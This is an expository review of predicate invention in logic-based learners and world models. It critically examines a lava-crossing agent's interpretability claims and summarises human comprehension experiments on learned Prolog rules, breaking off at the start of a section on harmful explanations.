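# Interpretability of Invented Predicates in Learned World Models

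## Invented predicates, world models and four questions about them

Predicate invention is a machine learning technique in which a program that learns logical rules also introduces new symbols and uses them in those rules. Each new symbol stands for a property or relation that was in neither the program's data nor the knowledge its designers gave it. Researchers have worked on the technique since the 1980s, and some now apply it to agents, including robots, that learn a description of their surroundings and use it to plan. A well-chosen symbol can make such a description much shorter. Many researchers also hope that people could read the description, but whether they can depends a good deal on what "read" means.

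### Predicates and rules

A predicate is a symbol for a property or relation that is true or false of given objects. Applying it to particular objects gives an atom, the smallest statement that can be true or false. For example, Cropper and Dumančić write "Alice enjoys lego" as the atom `enjoys_lego(alice)` in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (2020). A predicate with two places describes a relation, such as `parent(X,Y)`, which is true when X is a parent of Y.

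Rules derive new atoms from old ones. A toy rule from the same introduction looks like this:

```
happy(A) :- lego_builder(A), enjoys_lego(A).
```

The left side of the rule is the head and the right side is the body. A comma means "and". The head is true whenever everything in the body is true, so anyone who builds lego for a living and enjoys it is happy. A set of such rules is a logic program. Most systems of this kind adopt the closed-world assumption, under which anything not known to be true counts as false, so nobody has to state that Bob dislikes lego.

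Inductive logic programming is the branch of machine learning that finds such rules automatically. The learner starts from background knowledge, positive examples (Alice is happy) and negative examples (Bob is not). It then searches for rules that, together with the background knowledge, imply all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The designers supply the predicates in the background knowledge, which are called primitive predicates. Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues (2021), in *Inductive logic programming at 30*, observe that suitable background knowledge can be difficult and expensive to obtain, and that critics often fault the field for relying on hand-made knowledge. A learner that could add predicates of its own would need less hand-made knowledge.

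### The grandparent example

The usual illustration comes from family relations, and Cropper and Morel (2021), in *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures*, set it out in full. The learner knows who is whose mother and who is whose father, and has to find a definition of "grandparent". Without invention it must spell out every route:

```
grandparent(X,Y) :- mother(X,Z), mother(Z,Y).
grandparent(X,Y) :- mother(X,Z), father(Z,Y).
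grandparent(X,Y) :- father(X,Z), mother(Z,Y).
grandparent(X,Y) :- father(X,Z), father(Z,Y).
```

With invention it can learn this instead:

```
grandparent(X,Y) :- inv(X,Z), inv(Z,Y).
inv(X,Y) :- mother(X,Y).
inv(X,Y) :- father(X,Y).
```

Under the two rules for `inv`, `inv(X,Y)` holds if X is either the mother or the father of Y. Most people will read `inv` as "parent", but that word isn't in the learner's vocabulary. The learner introduced `inv` because the second program is shorter, with seven literals (atoms, counting both heads and bodies) instead of twelve. POPPI, the system that Cropper and Morel built, tries small programs first and allows more literals only when it has run out of candidates at the current size, so it tends to invent symbols that save literals.

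Their formal definition is short. Let B be the background knowledge, E⁺ and E⁻ the positive and negative examples, H the learned program, and ps(P) the set of predicate symbols that occur in a program P. Then H contains an invented predicate if and only if

```
ps(H) ∖ ps(B ∪ E⁺ ∪ E⁻) ≠ ∅
```

In words, H uses at least one symbol that occurs in neither the background knowledge nor the examples.

Invention is *necessary* when the learner's hypothesis space, the set of all programs it may consider, contains no solution without an invented symbol. It is *useful* when some solution with invented symbols has fewer literals in total than any solution without them. (The printed definition requires that solution to have fewer literals than every solution, including itself, which is impossible, so the intended comparison must be with solutions that have no invented symbols.) In the grandparent case,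 invention is useful but not necessary, since the four-rule program works without it.

A second example of theirs shows how much depends on the restrictions a learner works under. The task is to remove the first four elements of a list, given a primitive `tail(X,Y)` that holds when Y is X without its first element. An older system, Metagol, builds rules from templates that its user supplies, and the template in this example allows exactly two conditions in a body. Metagol gets round the limit by inventing a predicate:

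```
f(X,Y) :- inv(X,Z), inv(Z,Y).
inv(X,Y) :- tail(X,Z), tail(Z,Y).
```

`inv` means "remove two elements". A learner that could write longer rules could chain four uses of `tail` in a single rule, using five literals instead of the six above. So the predicate doesn't reduce the number of literals, and exists only because the template kept the rules short. A reader can understand it easily, though few people would have noticed that the concept was missing.

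Neither definition mentions people. Necessity concerns what the learner can express, and usefulness concerns program length. Cropper and colleagues compare predicate invention to writing helper functions, which programmers do to avoid repetition or to make code more readable. Minimising literals serves only the first aim. Knorf, one of the systems in their survey, compresses programs after learning by revising the invented predicates and adding others wherever that makes the whole program smaller. It can cut the number of literals by half or more. Shorter programs are often more readable, as with "parent", but the procedure does not ensure this.

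### World models and grounding

A world model is a learned description of how states change, which an agent uses to predict and plan. In a symbolic world model, a state is a set of atoms about particular objects, and rules describe how one state changes into the next. When a robot moves from the kitchen to the hall, the model adds `at(robot,hall)`, deletes `at(robot,kitchen)` and leaves everything else unchanged. *Continual learning and refinement of causal models through dynamic predicate invention* (2026) uses such a model, written as a logic program with rules for additions, rules for deletions and a set of invented predicates. Planning researchers have a standard notation for similar models. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025), for example, a planning domain consists of object types, predicates and action templates.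 A planner can then search for a sequence of actions whose predicted outcome includes the goal.

Suppose, to take a made-up case, that a robot learns about locked doors. Its designers have supplied `colour` and `holding`, and the robot finds that doors open on some attempts and not on others. It might invent this:

```
inv1(D) :- colour(D,C), holding(K), colour(K,C).
```

A door satisfies `inv1` when the robot is holding something of the same colour. In a world where the robot only picks up keys, `inv1` perfectly predicts which doors will open, and a person would probably label it "can be unlocked". But a red door also satisfies `inv1` when the robot is holding a red ball.

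All of this requires a way to determine which atoms are true. Grounding links a symbol to the observations of which it is true. In the family example, somebody typed in the facts, but a robot must determine from camera images whether `holding(K)` is true. *ExoPredicator* (2025) avoids this problem by assuming that the agent already receives every object feature it needs, so no predicate has to be grounded in image data. *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025) addresses it by training neural networks to classify whether a predicate holds in a scene.

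The choice affects what a person can read. An invented predicate defined by a rule is grounded in the primitives in that rule. If the predicate is a trained classifier, there may be no rule, only a network and its outputs. Dumančić, Meert and Blockeel (2016), in *Theory reconstruction*, hold that a learner's new concepts should be explained in terms of observable ones. They also count each hidden unit of a neural network as a simple invented predicate, because its state depends on the units in the layer below. That dependence is formally an explanation, but few people could use it.

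### What "interpretable" might mean

Researchers apply the word to all of these systems. *SkillWrapper* (2025) describes the predicates that recent methods obtain from language models and vision-language models as "directly human-interpretable", and its table of rival methods gives interpretability a single column. Cropper and Dumančić write that people can easily read logic programs, because logic resembles natural language. The two claims concern different things, since a predicate with a familiar English name may have a neural network underneath, and a rule in plain logic may define something nobody has a name for. At least four questions are in play:

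- Can a person follow the definition?
- Does the predicate match a concept that people have or can learn?
- Does it track one factor, or several at once?
- Does the agent's decision depend on it?

To follow a definition, a reader must be able to apply it to new cases, not just understand each word. Cropper and Dumančić reproduce a drug-design rule learned by a system called Golem. Under this rule, drug A is more active than drug B if B has no substitutions at two positions and a flexibility above 6 at a third, while A has a certain polarisability there, a hydrogen-donor value of zero and less flexibility than B. Every condition is explicit, but we would have to test whether a reader could use the rule to rank two new drugs correctly. In 1988, Donald Michie proposed that the strongest form of machine learning should have to pass such a test, with the learned rules demonstrably improving a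 person's own performance. Researchers have since run trials of this kind with human participants.

Whether a predicate matches a human concept is a further question. On the family data, `inv` and "parent" pick out the same pairs of people. The ordinary concept, though, also covers adoptive parents and includes the knowledge that parents are older than their children, and the two rules contain neither. A reader who replaces `inv` with "parent" adds this extra meaning without noticing. But a predicate that fits no existing word can still be meaningful. Cropper and Morel mention Galileo's acceleration and Joule's thermal energy as new predicates in science, and people learned to use both. The question therefore has to include concepts that people could acquire.

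Whether a predicate tracks a single generative factor is another separate question. A generative factor is one of the underlying variables, such as shape or position, that produce an observation. A predicate that is true of anything red and of anything near a wall mixes two factors, even though its definition is two short, simple rules. Ordinary concepts can mix factors too. "Ripe" depends on both colour and softness, so a good match with a human concept is not evidence that a predicate tracks only one factor. Researchers call a representation disentangled when each of its elements responds to at most one factor, and this property has its own formal definitions and measures.

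A predicate can also have a clear definition, a good name and a single factor behind it, and still have no effect on what the agent does. The robot might keep `inv1` in its world model while a separate neural network, trained on past rewards, picks the actions. POPPI offers a partial safeguard by keeping unused symbols out of the program. It requires every invented symbol in the head of a rule to appear in the body of a rule too, and every rule to connect back to the predicate the learner was asked to define. These requirements do not show which rules led to a particular conclusion, and they do not apply to anything the agent runs alongside the program.

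### Wishful mnemonics

In "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized, among other things, his own field's habit of using suggestive names, which he called wishful mnemonics. Ireson-Paine, in a later appreciation also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, explains these as identifiers that describe what the programmer would like a program to do rather than what it does. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes the central passage, in which McDermott argues that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND is begging the question "until proven innocent". McDermott says the researcher should call it G0034 instead, and then see whether he can persuade anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

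McDermott applied the same test to symbols for concepts. Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You* recounts his example of a program that represents happiness as a state of mind by linking a node called HAPPINESS to one called STATE-OF-MIND. The program looks much less impressive when the second node is called G1073. The essay adds that suggestive names, once deleted from such a program, "don't grow back", because the nodes contained nothing else. Mitchell finds the same habit in the titles of benchmarks, since a machine can score well on a test of "language understanding" by exploiting statistical shortcuts in the data.

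Invented predicates start out on the right side of this test, since a symbol like `inv` is already as blank as G0034. The wishful step comes afterwards, when a person or a language model writes "parent" over it. So the test can run in reverse: begin with the blank symbol, and see whether the name grows back from the definition. For `inv` it does, but only because `mother` and `father` still have their English names. Blank those out as well and the program becomes:

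```
g4(X,Y) :- g3(X,Z), g3(Z,Y).
g3(X,Y) :- g1(X,Y).
g3(X,Y) :- g2(X,Y).
```

These rules could describe grandparents or journeys with one change of plane, where `g1` and `g2` are the routes of two airlines. The rules fit both readings equally well, so the meaning a reader finds in `inv` comes from the primitives and from whatever grounds them.

Explicit rules can be defended against McDermott's complaint about nodes with nothing inside, because a rule-based invented predicate comes with a definition that anyone can read. A person who had labelled `inv1` "can be unlocked" could read the rule, notice that it never requires the object to be a key, and correct either the label or the rule. The weights of a neural network cannot be checked as simply. Cropper and Dumančić make the same argument from science, citing a 1994 statement by Srinivasan and colleagues that an acceptable theory must be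 "understandable and open to critical analysis".

The reply seems right, but only for mismatches between a name and a definition. It weakens as definitions build on one another. Cropper and colleagues describe a version of Metagol that builds a hierarchy of programs by reusing its solutions to easy tasks in harder ones. A reader of the top layer has to unfold every layer beneath it to reach the primitives. Inspection also fails to catch grounding errors. If the classifier behind `holding` responds to the robot's raised arm instead of to an object in its gripper, the rule for `inv1` will read the same as it would if the classifier were correct.

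## The lava-crossing agent and its claim of meaningful, disentangled concepts

*Continual learning and refinement of causal models through dynamic predicate invention*, by Enrique Crespo-Fernández, Oliver Ray, Telmo de Menezes e Silva Filho and Peter Flach, describes an agent that learns the rules of a grid world and invents predicates as it moves around. The definitions in its world model are short enough to check by hand. The abstract calls the invented predicates "semantically meaningful" and describes them as "a hierarchy of disentangled, high-quality concepts". The test task is Lava Crossing, from MiniHack, a collection of small tasks based on the computer game NetHack. The agent must cross a grid to reach a goal, and it dies if it steps into lava.

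### Predicting, checking and repairing

The agent receives each state as a set of atoms. The world is deterministic and fully observable, which means that an action in a given state always has the same result and that the agent can see everything relevant. At every step the model predicts the next state:

```
S(t+1) = (S(t) ∖ D) ∪ A
```

Here S(t) is the state at step t, D is the set of atoms that the model's rules delete, and A is the set that they add. All other atoms are assumed to stay the same (the inertia assumption), so the agent doesn't have to check the facts that did not change.

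The agent then compares the model's prediction with what happened. If something changed and the model did not predict it, the agent looks for new rules that would have predicted it. If the model predicted a change that did not happen, the agent deletes the rules responsible. The agent begins with no rules, so it starts searching for them at the first change it sees.

One wrong prediction is enough to delete a rule. That is reasonable in a deterministic world, but a robot with an unreliable camera could lose a correct rule to a single misread image. The authors suggest probabilistic logic as a topic for later work.

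### Metarules and the invention step

The search for new rules would be hopeless if the agent had to consider every possible rule, so it fills in templates called metarules. Crespo-Fernández and colleagues give two examples:

```
chain:       P(X,Y) :- Q(X,Z), R(Z,Y).
absorption:  P(X,Y) :- Q(X,Y), R(Y).
```

P, Q and R are placeholders for predicates. Cropper and Dumančić illustrate the chain metarule with family relations. If P is "grandparent" and Q and R are both "parent", the template becomes the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. The absorption metarule takes an existing relation and adds a condition on its second member.

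Suppose the agent has just died, and nothing in its model predicted `dead(agent)`. The search takes that atom as the thing to explain:

1. Pick a metarule whose head can match the atom, and fill in the head.
2. Look at each condition in the body. If it is primitive, or follows from the background knowledge, keep it.
3. Otherwise, treat the condition as a new thing to explain and return to step 1, one level deeper. This produces an invented predicate and a rule that defines it.
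4. Stop when every condition rests on primitives, or abandon the attempt at a fixed maximum depth.

Before the agent adds an invented predicate, it computes a code (a "canonical hash") from the conditions in the new rule's body and checks it against a registry of all the predicates it has invented. If the registry already holds a predicate with the same code, the agent uses that one and discards the duplicate. The agent can therefore reuse a predicate it invented to explain movement when it later explains death.

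Following an earlier system called Louise, the agent collects every filled-in metarule that explains the change, rather than choosing a single best explanation. It then discards any that make false predictions. The appendix proves that if the metarules can produce a correct model within the depth limit, the final program will contain it. The program may also contain other rules that have made no false predictions.

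### Five predicates and one death

The paper's opening figure prints five of the invented predicates, with an English label for each. Here they are from the bottom of the hierarchy upwards, with the labels slightly shortened:

```
p4(A,B)   :- at(A,B), alive(A).          % A alive at B
p3(A,C,D) :- p4(A,B), adjacent(B,C,D).   % surroundings of A
p2(A,B)   :- move(C), p3(A,C,B).         % A moving towards B
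p1(A,B)   :- p2(A,B), not wall(B).       % valid move
p5(A)     :- p2(A,B), is_lava(B).        % moving into lava
```

Two further rules turn these into predictions about the next state. If `p1(A,B)` holds now, A will be at B, and if `p5(A)` holds now, A will be dead. Two constraints prevent anything from being in two places at once or both alive and dead.

To see how the model predicts a death, suppose that the agent is alive in cell 34, that cell 35 to its east contains lava, and that it considers moving east. (`adjacent(B,C,D)` presumably means that D is the next cell from B in direction C.)

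- The agent is alive at 34, so `p4(agent,34)` holds.
- Cell 35 is next to 34 in the direction east, so `p3(agent,east,35)` holds.
- The move is east, so `p2(agent,35)` holds.
- Cell 35 is lava, so `p5(agent)` holds, and the model predicts `dead(agent)`.

Lava is not a wall, so `p1(agent,35)` holds and the model also predicts that the agent will be at 35. The constraints then delete `alive(agent)` and `at(agent,34)`, which conflict with the new atoms. From then on, `p4` is false because it requires a living agent. The other four predicates all depend on `p4`, so the model predicts no further movement.

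The agent chooses its actions by running an off-the-shelf planning algorithm on this model. The planner can therefore reject the move east because of `p5`, before the agent makes it. Some readable models are not connected to behaviour in this way.

### What the agent achieved

In a single run on a 10×10 grid, the model settled at 43 clauses by step 23 (step 20, according to the main text). Of these, 28 define invented predicates, 13 are dynamics rules, such as those for movement and death, and two are constraints. The model grew whenever something unexpected happened and shrank when rules failed. By the end, its prediction error was zero.

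The agent reached the goal in its second episode, after one failure. Crespo-Fernández and colleagues compared it with an agent trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method for neural networks. The PPO agent first reached the goal at around episode 129, and its performance did not begin to settle until about episode 300. The gap is large, but the researchers say they would expect a logic-based learner to do better on a grid world. The logic-based agent receives atoms that already distinguish lava from walls. The neural network started with pre-trained image-processing layers, but presumably still had to learn which parts of the scene mattered.

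Another result is more relevant to the quality of the concepts. The authors report that the model learned on the small grid also worked on a larger one without further training. They give no figures for this test, but the rules make the claim credible. None of the printed rules mentions a particular cell, and the program computes `adjacent` when needed instead of looking it up in a table of the whole grid. A concept that only encoded the lava's positions on one map would have failed on the larger grid.

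The size of the grid is also absent from the authors' bound on the cost of a repair, which is proportional to

```
|M| × |P|^k × Dmax
```

where |M| is the number of metarules, |P| is the number of predicates of a suitable type, k is the size of the templates (typically 2) and Dmax is the maximum depth.

### How much of the meaning came from people

The designers supplied seven of the predicates in the printed rules: `at`, `alive`, `dead`, `move`, `adjacent`, `wall` and `is_lava`. The agent discovered that entering lava kills and found a useful way to divide up the conditions for this, but it did not have to discover lava, or even the difference between being alive and dead.

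McDermott's test gives a mixed result here. If we replace `is_lava` with `g7`, we can no longer tell from the definition of `p5` what is in the cell. But we can still tell from the rule for dying that entering a `g7` cell is fatal, so we might reasonably call `p5` "entering a deadly cell". The predicate gets some of its meaning from its consequences, which is an advantage of putting it in a world model. However, we could not recover the word "lava", and we can infer "deadly" only if `dead` keeps its English name.

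The user also assigns types to the primitives by hand, and invented predicates inherit them. These types restrict the kinds of object each predicate can apply to.

The contribution of the metarules is harder to judge. Crespo-Fernández and colleagues say that users choose the metarules, but that they are general enough to reuse in other domains and the agent can often make up for a missing one by combining others. But the two metarules they print both define two-place relations, and no combination of them could produce `p3`, which has three places, or `p5`, which has one. The designers must have supplied other metarules, which the paper does not list.

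*A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* (2021) calls choosing metarules "a major open problem", because every extra metarule enlarges the search, while too few leave the learner unable to express the required rules. Cropper and Morel point out that with insufficient metarules such a learner finds no solution, with or without predicate invention. A user who knows the domain well can therefore make success much more likely by choosing suitable metarules, without writing any rules themselves.

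The human contribution to the metarules may shrink. *Meta-Interpretive Learning as Metarule Specialisation* (2021) presents TOIL, a system that learns metarules from examples, background knowledge and more general templates. When TOIL's metarules replaced the hand-written ones in Louise, Louise kept its accuracy but took slightly longer to train. The lava agent builds on Louise, so the same approach might work for it.

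The designers did not put the five concepts in by hand. Cropper and colleagues explain that some older systems required users to declare each invented symbol in advance, including the number and types of its arguments. Nobody declared `p2` in advance. The designers did supply the primitives by hand, and the lava-crossing paper openly describes learning them, in place of "hand-engineered domain encoding", as future work.

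### Do the labels fit?

The paper's direct evidence that the predicates match human concepts is one four-sentence paragraph and the opening figure. The paper reports no trial in which other people tried to read or use the rules. The caption describes the rules in the figure as a selection but doesn't explain how they were chosen. The appendix describes the search and gives the completeness proof and pseudocode for the main loop, but it doesn't include the full program. If the figure and the 43 clauses come from the same run, 23 of the 28 invented predicates are missing, and we can't tell whether they are as easy to label as the five in the figure.

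The algorithm doesn't produce English, so the authors must have written the labels themselves. The labels are mostly good, but at least two imply more than the definitions support.

`p1`, labelled "valid move", means only that no wall is in the way, so it is true even when the agent steps into lava, as the example above shows. The label doesn't affect the planner, which uses only the rule, but a person who took "valid" to mean "safe" would wrongly conclude that the model treats stepping into lava as safe.

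`p2` has a subtler problem, because its label, "A moving towards B", fits it only in a world with one living creature. The condition `move(C)` gives the direction of the move but not who is moving. If we added a second creature, `p2` would be true of that creature whenever the agent moved, unless the types prevented this, and the model would predict that the two move together.

The paper also refers to a "danger" concept, which seems to be `p5` again. Danger is much broader than moving into lava. The two coincide in Lava Crossing because nothing else there is dangerous, but `p5` would stay false if a monster attacked.

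These errors are small, and the best argument for the paper's approach is that anyone can find them in a few minutes. Readers can check the model this way at every step of learning. The paper's description of the model's interpretability as "immediate" is harder to defend, because readers have to do the checking themselves and the labels can discourage them from doing it.

The authors also argue that `p2` demonstrates hierarchical abstraction rather than "flat correlations", because it appears in the definitions behind both movement and death. This argument has some merit, since a concept that helps explain two different effects is less likely to be an accident than one that explains a single effect. But the registry is designed to produce such reuse, and it would be just as likely to reuse an unintelligible predicate.

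### Two predicates with the same meaning

Crespo-Fernández and colleagues describe a registry that checks for duplicate predicates using a code computed from the conditions in a rule. This code can show that two rules have the same conditions, even in a different order or with different variable names, but not that two different sets of conditions are true of the same things. The check therefore doesn't support their claim that the registry prevents the agent from inventing a predicate when a "semantically equivalent" one already exists.

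The printed predicates provide an example. Consider a possible rival to `p5`:

```
p5(A) :- p2(A,B), is_lava(B).
q(A)  :- p1(A,B), is_lava(B).
```

The second rule uses `p1`, which adds the condition that B is not a wall. If no cell is both wall and lava, that condition makes no difference, and `p5` and `q` are true of exactly the same things. Their bodies differ, so their codes should differ and the registry would keep both. Experience can't remove either one, because they always make the same predictions.

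The agent can also create duplicates by combining the same conditions in a different order. `p3` first joins `at` with `alive` and then adds `adjacent`. Joining `at` with `adjacent` first and then adding `alive` would produce a predicate with the same meaning but different rules. Expanding every invented predicate into primitives would reveal this kind of duplicate. It would not reveal that `p5` and `q` are equivalent, because that depends on a fact about the map.

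A more direct check would compare which objects satisfy each predicate in every state the agent has visited. That would catch `p5` and `q`, although two predicates that agree in every visited state might still disagree in a new one. The main loop includes a step called `CompressAndGC`, which may remove some duplicates, but the authors do not explain what it does.

We don't know how many of the 28 predicates are duplicates. Some probably are, because the method keeps every explanation that survives, and 13 dynamics rules seems like a lot for a task whose two printed rules already cover moving and dying. Duplicates make the model harder to understand, because readers naturally assume that two symbols mean different things.

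### In what sense are the concepts disentangled?

The paper does not measure disentanglement, although researchers who work with images have developed several ways to do so. If "disentangled" means that each element responds to at most one generative factor, the five printed predicates are not disentangled. Even `p4`, the simplest, depends on both where the agent is and whether it is alive. `p5` also depends on the chosen move and the location of the lava. A predicate that predicts death by lava has to combine several factors, so this is not a defect in the rules.

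The intended audience may have influenced the choice of word. Crespo Fernández lists the paper as a submission to the *Workshop on Unifying Concept Representation Learning* at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. The workshop's description presents disentangled representations as a possible remedy for concept leakage, in which a concept contains information that its name does not cover. It also states that researchers have not settled what properties "high-quality" concepts should have.

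The paper uses the verb "disentangles" once more, when it reports that prediction error fell to zero. There it refers to separating real causal mechanisms from "transient noise". The world is deterministic, so the noise must consist of rules that fitted the early observations by coincidence. Removing those rules makes the model more accurate, which is a real achievement, but it doesn't show that each concept tracks only one thing.

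A more generous reading is that the model is modular. `p2` covers the attempt to move, and other rules cover its consequences, with `p1` handling walls and `p5` handling lava. If lava became harmless, the agent would wrongly predict its death once, then delete the rule for dying and keep its rules for movement. The printed rules support a claim of modularity, and the authors could have tested it by changing the effect of lava halfway through a run and counting how many of the 43 clauses the agent had to replace.

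## Family trees and a fictitious chemistry: testing whether people understand learned rules

In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, published eight years before the lava-crossing paper, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) worked out how to test whether people can use learned rules. They adapted school comprehension tests, which score children's answers to questions about a passage, by replacing the passage with a logic program.

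### Michie's criteria

Donald Michie's 1988 test, mentioned earlier, belongs to a distinction between three kinds of learner:

- A *weak* learner makes better predictions as it receives more data.
- A *strong* learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols.
- An *ultra-strong* learner also teaches what it has learned to people, who then perform better than they would have done by studying the data alone.

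The lava-crossing agent meets the strong criterion, as does any learner that produces a logic program, even an unreadable one. Only the ultra-strong criterion requires evidence about people, and it is fairly hard to meet because people can learn a lot from examples without help. Muggleton and colleagues knew of no documented attempt to show that a system had met it, which they attributed to the lack of a working definition of comprehension. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that ultra-strong learning should be a central objective for AI systems that do scientific research.

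### Turning comprehension into a score

Let S be a group of people and P a program. Muggleton and colleagues define the following measures:

- **Comprehensibility**, C(S,P), is the mean accuracy with which people in S can use P to classify new cases, after studying it briefly and without seeing it again.
- **Inspection time**, T(S,P), is the mean time they spend studying P before they apply it.
- **Predicate recognition**, R(S,p), is the proportion of times that people give the correct familiar name to a predicate p that they see under an unfamiliar one.
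- **Textual complexity**, Sz(P), is the number of times that predicate symbols, function symbols and variables occur in P.

The researchers call a predicate symbol public if everyone in the group already knows it, and private otherwise. To most people `mother` is public and `q2` is private, but a symbol could be private to students and public to chemists. They expected comprehensibility to increase with recognition and decrease with inspection time and textual complexity.

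Under these definitions, someone who applies a rule without knowing what it is about can still get full marks. Comprehensibility therefore measures whether people can follow a definition, while recognition comes closer to measuring whether the predicate matches a concept they already have.

### Four family relations

The first experiment took place at the University of Osnabrück in April 2016. Muggleton and colleagues analysed the answers of 78 cognitive science students, all of whom had taken at least one course in the logic programming language Prolog. They excluded three students who did not finish and six who answered "don't know" to more than half of the questions. The second exclusion probably raised average scores slightly, since it removed people who had understood very little.

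Each student received a set of family facts and four programs, in the order grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. Every program called its target relation `p`, so the students had to work out which relation it was. The experiment varied three things, giving a 2×2×2 design:

- Some students saw `father`, `mother` and ordinary first names. Others saw `q1`, `q2` and two-letter codes.
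- Each student saw two of the programs with an extra predicate `p1`, which means "parent", and the other two without it.
- Some students had to suggest a meaningful name for `p` (and for `p1`, if present) before they answered questions about the program. Others did so afterwards.

`p1` has the same definition as `inv` in the earlier grandparent example. The great-grandparent program takes eight rules without `p1`, one for each sequence of fathers and mothers, but needs only one rule beyond the definition of `p1` if it chains three uses of it. The ancestor program is short in both versions but harder to follow, because `p` appears in its own definition: X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y, or a parent of some ancestor of Y.

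Each program had seven questions. Five asked whether the relation held between two people, and two asked who stood in the relation to a given person, with four possible answers. Every question also had a "don't know" option. A student who guessed every answer would score 3 on average. The test was slightly easier than the definition of comprehensibility implies, because the program appeared again next to the first question.

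The table gives the mean scores out of seven, with the number of students in brackets.

| Program | Correct name | Incorrect name | No name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6.68 (28) | 5.15 (46) | 4.75 (4) |
| Grandparent | 6.56 (50) | 5.04 (23) | 3.40 (5) |
| Great-grandparent | 6.76 (54) | 5.78 (18) | 3.00 (6) |
| Ancestor | 5.75 (32) | 3.08 (39) | 2.86 (7) |

On every program, students who named the relation correctly scored significantly higher than those who named it incorrectly (p < 0.001). But on the first three programs, students with incorrect names still did much better than chance. Many of their names were only slightly wrong, such as "grandfather" for grandparent. Some students who saw unfamiliar symbols gave abstract descriptions, such as "X and Y are connected via an internode", which describes the grandparent rules reasonably well without mentioning family.

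For ancestor, by contrast, students who gave an incorrect name scored about what they would have got by guessing. A typical wrong name was "related", which is far too broad. They may have struggled with the recursion, but ancestor also came last, when they may have been tired.

### Did the names help?

The scores in the table don't establish that finding the right name helps people to use a rule, because nobody assigned students at random to know the right name. A student who is good at Prolog will probably do well both at naming relations and at answering questions about them. Some students also chose their names after answering the questions, so they may have worked out the name from the answers.

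The researchers randomised the order of the two tasks. If looking for a name helps, students who had to name the relation first should have scored higher, but in general they didn't, which surprised the researchers. This is only weak evidence that looking for a name doesn't help, because students in the other group could have named the relation in their heads. In a pilot study with 16 computer science students at Imperial College London, about a third wrote notes on their question sheets, and some of the notes show that students named the predicates first without being told to.

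The comparison of familiar and unfamiliar names for the primitives was randomised. Students who saw `mother` and `father` scored higher on average on all four programs, but the difference was statistically significant only for grandfather (1.55 points, p = 0.03). It was close to significant for great-grandparent (1.12 points, p = 0.069). This fits the earlier observation that much of the meaning of an invented predicate comes from the names of its primitives.

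The grandfather result needs some caution, though, because the two printed versions of that program define different relations:

```
p(X,Y) :- father(X,Z), father(Z,Y).   % without p1
p(X,Y) :- father(X,Z), mother(Z,Y).

p(X,Y) :- p1(X,Z), father(Z,Y).       % with p1
```

In the version without `p1`, X is a grandfather of Y. In the version with `p1`, X is a parent of Y's father, which includes paternal grandmothers and leaves out maternal grandfathers. The mistake may exist only in the published figure. If the students saw it too, it might help explain why 46 of the 78 gave the wrong name and why the effect of familiar names on this program depended on whether `p1` was present (p = 0.017).

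### Did the invented predicate help?

By the paper's measure of textual complexity, adding `p1` shortens the great-grandparent program from 96 symbols to 24. It also shortens grandparent from 36 to 21 and ancestor from 30 to 27, but lengthens grandfather from 18 to 21. If shorter programs are easier to understand, adding `p1` should help most with great-grandparent.

Among students who saw unfamiliar symbols and named the relation afterwards, those given `p1` scored about 1.6 points higher on great-grandparent (p = 0.09). Muggleton and colleagues count this as partial confirmation, which seems generous for an effect that misses the usual 0.05 threshold and appears in one combination of conditions on one program. On ancestor, the students who scored highest had unfamiliar symbols and no `p1`.

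So making a program four times shorter had at most a modest effect on how well people could use it. The eight long rules follow an obvious pattern, and perhaps readers who spot it work out the concept of "parent" for themselves. An invented predicate might help more where the pattern is harder to see, but this experiment didn't include such a case.

Students who took longer tended to have lower comprehension scores (r = −0.38), and those who named a relation incorrectly usually took longer to do so. The researchers suggest that when a person is slow to name a predicate, a learning system could show them some pairs of objects for which the predicate is true.

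### A relation without a word

Family relations are an easy test because everyone already knows them. For the second experiment, in December 2016, the researchers disguised the grandparent problem as chemistry. They asked 43 students with a good background in Prolog to imagine that they worked in a laboratory and had tested substances called `aa`, `ab` and so on for two reactions, `q1` and `q2`. The students received a list of the reactions, along with five pairs of substances that were "exothermic" and five that were not.

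Metagol, the template-based learner from the list example earlier, produced four rules from the data, one for each possible sequence of two reactions. This is one of them:

```
exothermic(X,Y) :- q2(X,Z), q1(Z,Y).
```

A pair of substances is exothermic if a chain of exactly two reactions, of either kind, leads from the first to the second. For example, `q2` turns `ac` into `ag` and `q1` turns `ag` into `an`, so `exothermic(ac,an)` is true.

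One group of 22 students first had to find the rule on their own. Thirteen wrote an answer, and only one was correct. A typical wrong answer gave the rule printed above but omitted the other three. Muggleton and colleagues excluded the successful student from the scores. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new pairs. After seeing Metagol's rules, they averaged 5.24 on a similar test (p < 0.001). The second group of 21 students did an unrelated task before seeing the rules. They averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from 5.24.

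The score of 1.76 is worse than guessing, presumably because many students chose "don't know", so part of the improvement may reflect a greater willingness to answer. Practice may also have helped the first group on its second test, but it can't explain the second group's 4.33, since those students had not taken the test before. The gap between 1.76 and 4.33 is about 3.7 standard errors and so unlikely to be due to chance. Both groups did better than guessing once they had the rules.

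English has no word for "connected by exactly two reactions of either kind", and the label `exothermic` didn't help, because the rules have nothing to do with heat. A few students may have recognised the grandparent pattern from their Prolog course. Even so, the result suggests that people can learn to apply an invented predicate that matches no concept they have a word for, provided the definition is short and they can read the notation.

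The evidence is less direct for invented predicates than for learned rules in general. Metagol's four rules contain no invented predicate. The first experiment did include one, but the researchers built those programs from standard Prolog teaching examples, and everyone already had the concept of a parent. No student had to use an unfamiliar predicate that a machine had invented. The programs were also small, with at most eight rules, compared with 43 clauses in the lava-crossing agent's model.

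### Explanations that made players worse

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, asked whether learned rules could also do damage. They define the explanatory effect of a learned program as a difference between two scores:

```
E_ex = C_ex − C
```

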